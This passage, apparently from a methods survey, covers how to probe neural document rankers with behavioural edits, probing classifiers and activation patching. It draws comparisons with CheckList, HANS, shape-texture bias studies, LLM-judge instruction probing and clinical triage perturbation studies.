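Patching requires two texts that differ in a known way, and the normalised effect also requires their scores to differ. Savolainen and colleagues struggled to produce a consistent score difference when they looked for heads that respond to document length. Adding a single word to a passage, whether a filler word or the irrelevant word "guantanamo", did not consistently lower its score. The score dropped consistently only when they doubled the passage's length with repetitions of "guantanamo" and compared it with a copy that had padding tokens in their place. They therefore needed a working behavioural probe before they could patch anything. Even then, no head stood out as clearly as in the term-frequency experiment.

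Once the comparison works, patching can distinguish between mechanisms that would have the same effect on the score. Suppose a probe shows that adding either "Quebec" or "Toronto" to a passage about Quebec raises its score. The ranker might have one mechanism for exact matches and another for related words, or a single mechanism for both. Scores alone may not show which. Lu and colleagues found that the same four final heads carried both effects, and that each head's importance was almost identical in the two tests (correlation 0.9996). This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, at least in the last stage.

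Patching can also reveal effects that cancel each other out. In a hypothetical example, an extra word leaves the score at 100, but patching one head raises it to 102 and patching another lowers it to 98. The normalised effect is undefined here because its denominator is zero, so the researcher has to use the raw changes of +2 and −2.

Direct changes to the network can isolate a property that text edits cannot. Replacing a rare word with a common one changes the meaning of the text as well as the rarity of the word. Lu and colleagues edited the embedding matrix so that the model treated a word as rarer while the text stayed the same. This is more selective than any edit to the document, although the values they changed may also encode something other than rarity.

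### Choosing a method

The table compares the three approaches. The cost row assumes 10,000 pairs and a model the size of TAS-B, with every head patched once per pair.

| | Behavioural probe | Probing classifier | Activation or path patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Scores or rankings | Activations | Activations, and a way to replace them during a run |
| Cost | 20,000 runs | 20,000 runs, plus a regression for each layer and property | 720,000 patched runs on top of the first 20,000; more for path patching |
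| Question answered | Does this property change the output? | Can someone recover this property from the activations? | Which parts of the network carry the change in output? |
| Models covered | Any ranker, including BM25 and commercial services | Networks with available weights | Networks with available weights, usually one or a few small ones per study |
| Typical error | Crediting the property with the effect of some other difference between the texts | Assuming that the ranker uses whatever the classifier can recover | Treating heads found with a few selected pairs as a general mechanism |

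Patching can distinguish between computations that produce the same scores, but flaws in the input pairs still affect its results. A passage with "snowfall" added to the end is as unnatural in a patching experiment as in a behavioural one, and the misplaced filler word changed which attention heads seemed important.

Patching also has problems. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results depend on the choice of texts, the size of the component patched and the measure of behaviour. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that a part whose activation is important may only be passing on a result computed in an earlier layer. The important attention heads may also differ between queries. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) ranks documents directly from attention and chooses heads for each query, because a fixed set can work less well.

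A behavioural probe is enough to find out whether repeating a keyword moves a page up in a search engine's results, or which of two rerankers handles typos better. Knowing which attention heads are involved would not change the answer. A probing classifier is enough to check whether a dense retriever's vectors still encode a property that another program needs to read from them, such as a document's language.

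Changing a ranker without retraining it requires looking inside it. To make a ranker less sensitive to repetition, for example, an engineer could use patching to find the heads responsible and then weaken them. But those heads may also help with ordinary matching, as MiniLM's do, and other heads may perform the same function instead. The engineer would have to run behavioural probes on the edited ranker to check whether it still favours repetition and whether any of its other preferences have changed.

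## The same method in language, vision and studies of model judgement

Researchers also use controlled input changes to study text classifiers, image classifiers and language models that make decisions. Some of these tests, unlike most ranker probes, require someone to decide beforehand how the model should respond.

### Tests with an expected result

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted black-box software testing to language models. In its method, CheckList, a tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling typos or negation, and writes tests for each. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline when the model is predicting sentiment. A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in one direction only. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet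 should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs labelled data, because each compares two outputs from the same model.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment model in late 2019. Switching the place names in tweets changed the model's prediction for 20.8 per cent of tweets, and adding a negative phrase raised the sentiment score by more than 0.1 for 34.6 per cent.

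The second figure corresponds to only one of the three shares behind an effect score, the share of cases that move the wrong way. A model that ignored insults would therefore pass this test perfectly. Reporting all three shares would distinguish it from a model that responds to insults correctly.

Similar tests could be written for a ranker. For example, misspelling a query word should hardly change the results, and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one should not raise a passage's score. These tests check whether the ranker behaves as it should, whereas MacAvaney and colleagues only describe how it behaves. Adding an expected result to each of their probes would turn them into CheckList tests.

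The list of abilities is useful even without expected results. In a small experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those given the list found an average of 5.5 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without guidance. People designing ranker probes might also overlook fewer properties if they started from a list.

### Testing for a particular shortcut

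*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

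Their dataset, HANS, covers this shortcut and two narrower ones. For each, it has 5,000 examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 in which it gives the wrong one. Four models, including BERT, were almost always right when the shortcut worked, but when it failed, their accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models did well on ordinary examples, so they were not answering "yes" to everything.

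McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the sentences were just confusing. Crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent accuracy and did almost equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so their errors did not fit the pattern that the shortcuts would produce.

The training data probably encouraged the word-overlap shortcut, since 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS greatly improved most of the models. But BERT still scored zero on one type of sentence that the researchers had left out of the added examples, so it had not fully learned the general rule. Some rankers trained on NevIR's negation pairs had a similar problem.

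For a ranker, the shortcut might be to prefer the passage with more query words. A proper test needs some pairs in which the passage with the answer has more query words and some in which it has fewer. A ranker that relies on the shortcut will do well on the first kind and badly on the second. In the combined test by Fayyaz and colleagues, dense retrievers usually preferred a short document without the answer, but every pair was designed to make the retriever fail. Adding pairs in which the same preferences favour the document with the answer would show how much of the failure is specific to those preferences.

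### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) studied whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time, recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. The first tests used silhouettes and edge drawings, which CNNs recognised less well than people did. However, the networks had trained on photographs and might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar.

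They therefore made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. Its shape bias rose to 81 per cent, which shows that the original preference depended heavily on the training data.

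*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) suggests that newer models that process both images and text rely on shape rather than texture by default. Prompts that ask about texture shift their answers but don't fundamentally change which cue they rely on. According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), these models also favour shape more than their own image-processing components do. The texture preference found in 2018 therefore doesn't hold for all neural networks.

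Critics have also questioned the original measurement. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8 per cent accuracy on shapes and 2 per cent on textures gets the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20 per cent. The measured bias also depends on which labels a model can choose from. When CNNs could use all their labels on the original images, they named the shape's category 4 per cent of the time on average and the texture's 21 per cent, which corresponds to a shape bias of 0.16. Restricting the labels raised these averages to 20 and 30 per cent, which corresponds to a shape bias of 0.40.

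The images may have favoured texture as well. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture also filled the background, which made it a stronger cue. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

### Removing one cue

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its normal accuracy a model kept. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent after they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent after they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. On the shuffled images, people kept 76 per cent and a ResNet-50 trained with more recent methods kept 62 per cent, so training accounted for much of the first model's weakness.

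These results don't contradict those of Geirhos and colleagues. A conflict test measures which cue a model follows when two conflict, whereas removing a cue measures how much accuracy depends on it when the others are still present. A model can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs.

There is a problem with comparing the two losses of accuracy, though, because shuffling an image may destroy more information than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. Using simple image features, they calculated how far apart the categories were relative to the variation within each category. If J is this ratio, the damage done by an edit is

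$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

When Jiang and colleagues matched the damage done by each edit, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes, which again suggests that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape. But they had also replaced shuffling with a smoother distortion. Four of the five CNNs had already lost more from blurring in a preliminary test that used one setting for each edit, without matching the damage. The change of edit may therefore explain part of the reversal.

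Ranker studies have the same problem when they compare edits. T5-large reacted more strongly to shuffled words (−0.76) than to typos (−0.27), but this doesn't show that it relies more on word order than on spelling, because shuffling affects whole sentences and the typos affected only some words. A fairer comparison would adjust both edits until people found the edited passages equally hard to use, and then compare the scores.

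### Conflicts and removals in a ranker

Suppose two properties of a passage are an answer to the query and extra repetitions of the query words. A conflict test compares a passage that has only the answer with one that has only the repetitions. Here are some invented scores:

| Passage | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and repetitions | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Answer only | 6.0 | 8.8 |
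| Repetitions only | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Repetition wins by 1.0 point with both rankers. But Ranker 1 loses 4.0 points without the repetitions and 3.0 without the answer, while Ranker 2 loses only 1.2 and 0.2. The results are related by subtraction:

$$R_{\text{rep}}-R_{\text{ans}}=(R_{\text{both}}-R_{\text{ans}})-(R_{\text{both}}-R_{\text{rep}})$$

This relation holds for any ranker with numerical scores, even if the properties interact. Measuring the effects of the two removals is therefore enough to calculate the conflict result without a separate test, but the effect of each removal can't be calculated from the conflict result alone. The relation applies to raw scores and not to accuracy, since a ranker may respond to a property and still be as accurate when that property is removed.

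Before making their conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues kept only shapes and textures that all four networks could recognise when each was shown alone. A ranker study could likewise check that the ranker responds to each property alone before testing the two in conflict. Otherwise, the ranker may favour one property only because the edit to the other was too weak.

The winner also depends on how strong each cue is. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) better accounts for this by using a method from research on human perception. It gives a model two slightly different cues to the same quantity and estimates the weight of each from the model's answer. With a ranker, a researcher could add repetitions one at a time to a passage without the answer until it ranks above a passage with the answer. The number of repetitions needed would be more informative than reporting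 only that repetition won.

### Changing a judge's instructions

Language models are often used as judges that score other texts, a task much like scoring a document for a query. *PRISM* (Yamamoto and Kuroki, 2026) probes such judges by changing their instructions rather than the texts. Yamamoto and Kuroki told the judge to give one attribute more or less weight than usual and recorded how its overall score changed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a news summary 6 out of 10. It gave the same summary 5 when told to put more weight on how much of the article's important content the summary covered, and 7 when told to put less weight on this.

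To correct the judge, Yamamoto and Kuroki used human ratings to learn how these changes relate to its errors, then adjusted its scores for new texts. On a set of stories, Sol's average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.462 to 0.546. For Jev, a model built to output scores, it rose from 0.459 to 0.599. Improvements on news summaries were smaller.

The probes depended heavily on the order of the texts when Jev scored 16 summaries in one prompt. Its responses had a correlation of 0.68 between two runs with the same order, but only 0.32 between different orders. Averaging over eight orders raised the correlation to 0.78. This is almost exactly what the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts for an average over k orders, where r is the correlation between single orders:

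$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.32 and k = 8, the formula gives 0.79. Reaching 0.9 would take about 20 orders. After a short trial to estimate r, researchers can use the formula to choose the number of shuffles when probing an LLM reranker.

Yamamoto and Kuroki also included a control instruction to weight the attribute "exactly as heavily as you normally would". Compared with this control, part of the response was the same whether they asked for more weight or less. At the standard wording, this shared part was 0.89 times as large as the part that depended on direction. A researcher who asked only for more weight could have mistaken one part for the other.

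Ranker probes could use the same check by making each edit in both directions. If adding a mention of "tulips" and removing one both lower a passage's score, awkward editing may be affecting the score as well as term frequency. Half the difference between the two edited scores estimates the effect of the edit's direction, and their average minus the original score estimates the effect common to both edits.

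The instructions are less useful for most rankers. An ordinary cross-encoder has no separate input for them, and a judge's response to "give length more weight" does not show how much weight it normally gives to length.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) changed the order of the answers or the grading instructions for a panel of judges, and separated the effect shared by the whole panel from each judge's own response. Ranker studies could extend the BM25 control in the same way, by checking the pairs for an unintended difference whenever very different rankers all respond alike.

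### Stated and inferred reasons

LLM rerankers can explain their choices, but the explanations may be wrong. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested such explanations on simpler decisions. Language models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. After choosing, each model named one attribute as the most important to its choice.

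The researchers inferred the most important attribute, or driver, from the choices themselves. If p is the probability of choosing option A and d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, in levels, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f$$

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes +1.5 and safety −2.0, so the formula predicts drug B because the safety difference outweighs the efficacy difference.

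Across four model families, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the models named the inferred driver 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement came from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally. In the quarter of cases with the largest gap between the top two contributions, the stated and inferred drivers differed 11.0 per cent of the time.

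Freedman and Toni then examined 314 cases in which the two drivers differed. Hiding the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of them, compared with 36.0 per cent for the stated one. Giving both options a medium rating instead produced a similar gap, 59.6 per cent against 30.6. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models did not always repeat a decision when the layout or random sampling varied. This variation should affect both figures about equally, so it does not explain the gap. Hiding a randomly chosen attribute in the same cases would help show whether the stated driver mattered more than other attributes.

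This design would improve attempts to explain rankers with simple formulas, such as the combinations of axioms that Völske and colleagues fitted. A researcher could take new documents, remove the property that supposedly contributes most, and see whether the order changes. The same test could compare the word identified by an explanation method with the word identified by a fitted formula. But removing one property without changing others is harder in a document than in a list of separate ratings.

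### Asking experts whether the edit matters

In a clinical triage study, Gourabathina and colleagues altered the tone or gender in patient descriptions. The study is a good example of how to check edits because they separately analysed cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. The five models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 percentage points of accuracy on these cases.

The effect depended strongly on the decision. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 0.7 points on whether the patient could manage at home, but 19.5 on whether the patient needed a test or referral. A ranker's response to an edit may vary just as much with the query, and so may a human assessor's. Deleting "in a vase" from a passage about tulips matters for "how long do tulips last in a vase" but hardly for "when do tulips bloom". People therefore need to judge each edited passage with its query, not just check whether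 it means roughly the same as the original.

### Which practices transfer to rankers

The table compares what each design changes, what it records and what it needs as a reference.

| Study | Change | Output | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Words in a text | Label and probability | The tester's expectation |
| McCoy and colleagues | Whether a shortcut gives the right answer | Yes or no | Whether one sentence implies the other |
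| Geirhos and colleagues | Shape and texture | Object category | None; people for comparison |
| Yamamoto and Kuroki | Weight given to an attribute | Score | Human ratings, to fit the correction |
| Freedman and Toni | Attribute shown to the model | Choice and stated reason | None |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Tone or gender | Three yes-or-no decisions | Doctors' majority verdict |
| MacAvaney and colleagues | One property of a document | Difference between two scores | None |

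Many rankers are easier to probe this way because they give continuous scores. If an edit weakens the evidence for "cat" without changing an image classifier's answer, a test that records only the answer will miss the effect. A ranker's score reveals this kind of change. LLM rerankers that return only an ordering lose much of this advantage.

Ranker probes also need no correct labels, but people are still a useful comparison. Geirhos and colleagues gave people and networks the same images, and a ranker study could ask people which of two passages they would place higher. If people saw no benefit in an added irrelevant sentence that raised T5-large's score, the model's preference would be a good candidate for correction. There would be less reason to remove a preference for fluent text if people shared it. The question should be neutral, since the icons in the image experiment may have influenced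 people's answers.

Expected results are harder to transfer to ranking. The correct label for a photograph of a cat doesn't depend on the other photographs in the test, but the value of a passage can depend on the other passages in the list. A passage that repeats an answer given higher in the list may add nothing, even if it would be useful on its own. An invariance test for a ranker therefore has to specify the query and, if it concerns the usefulness of the whole list, the other candidates.
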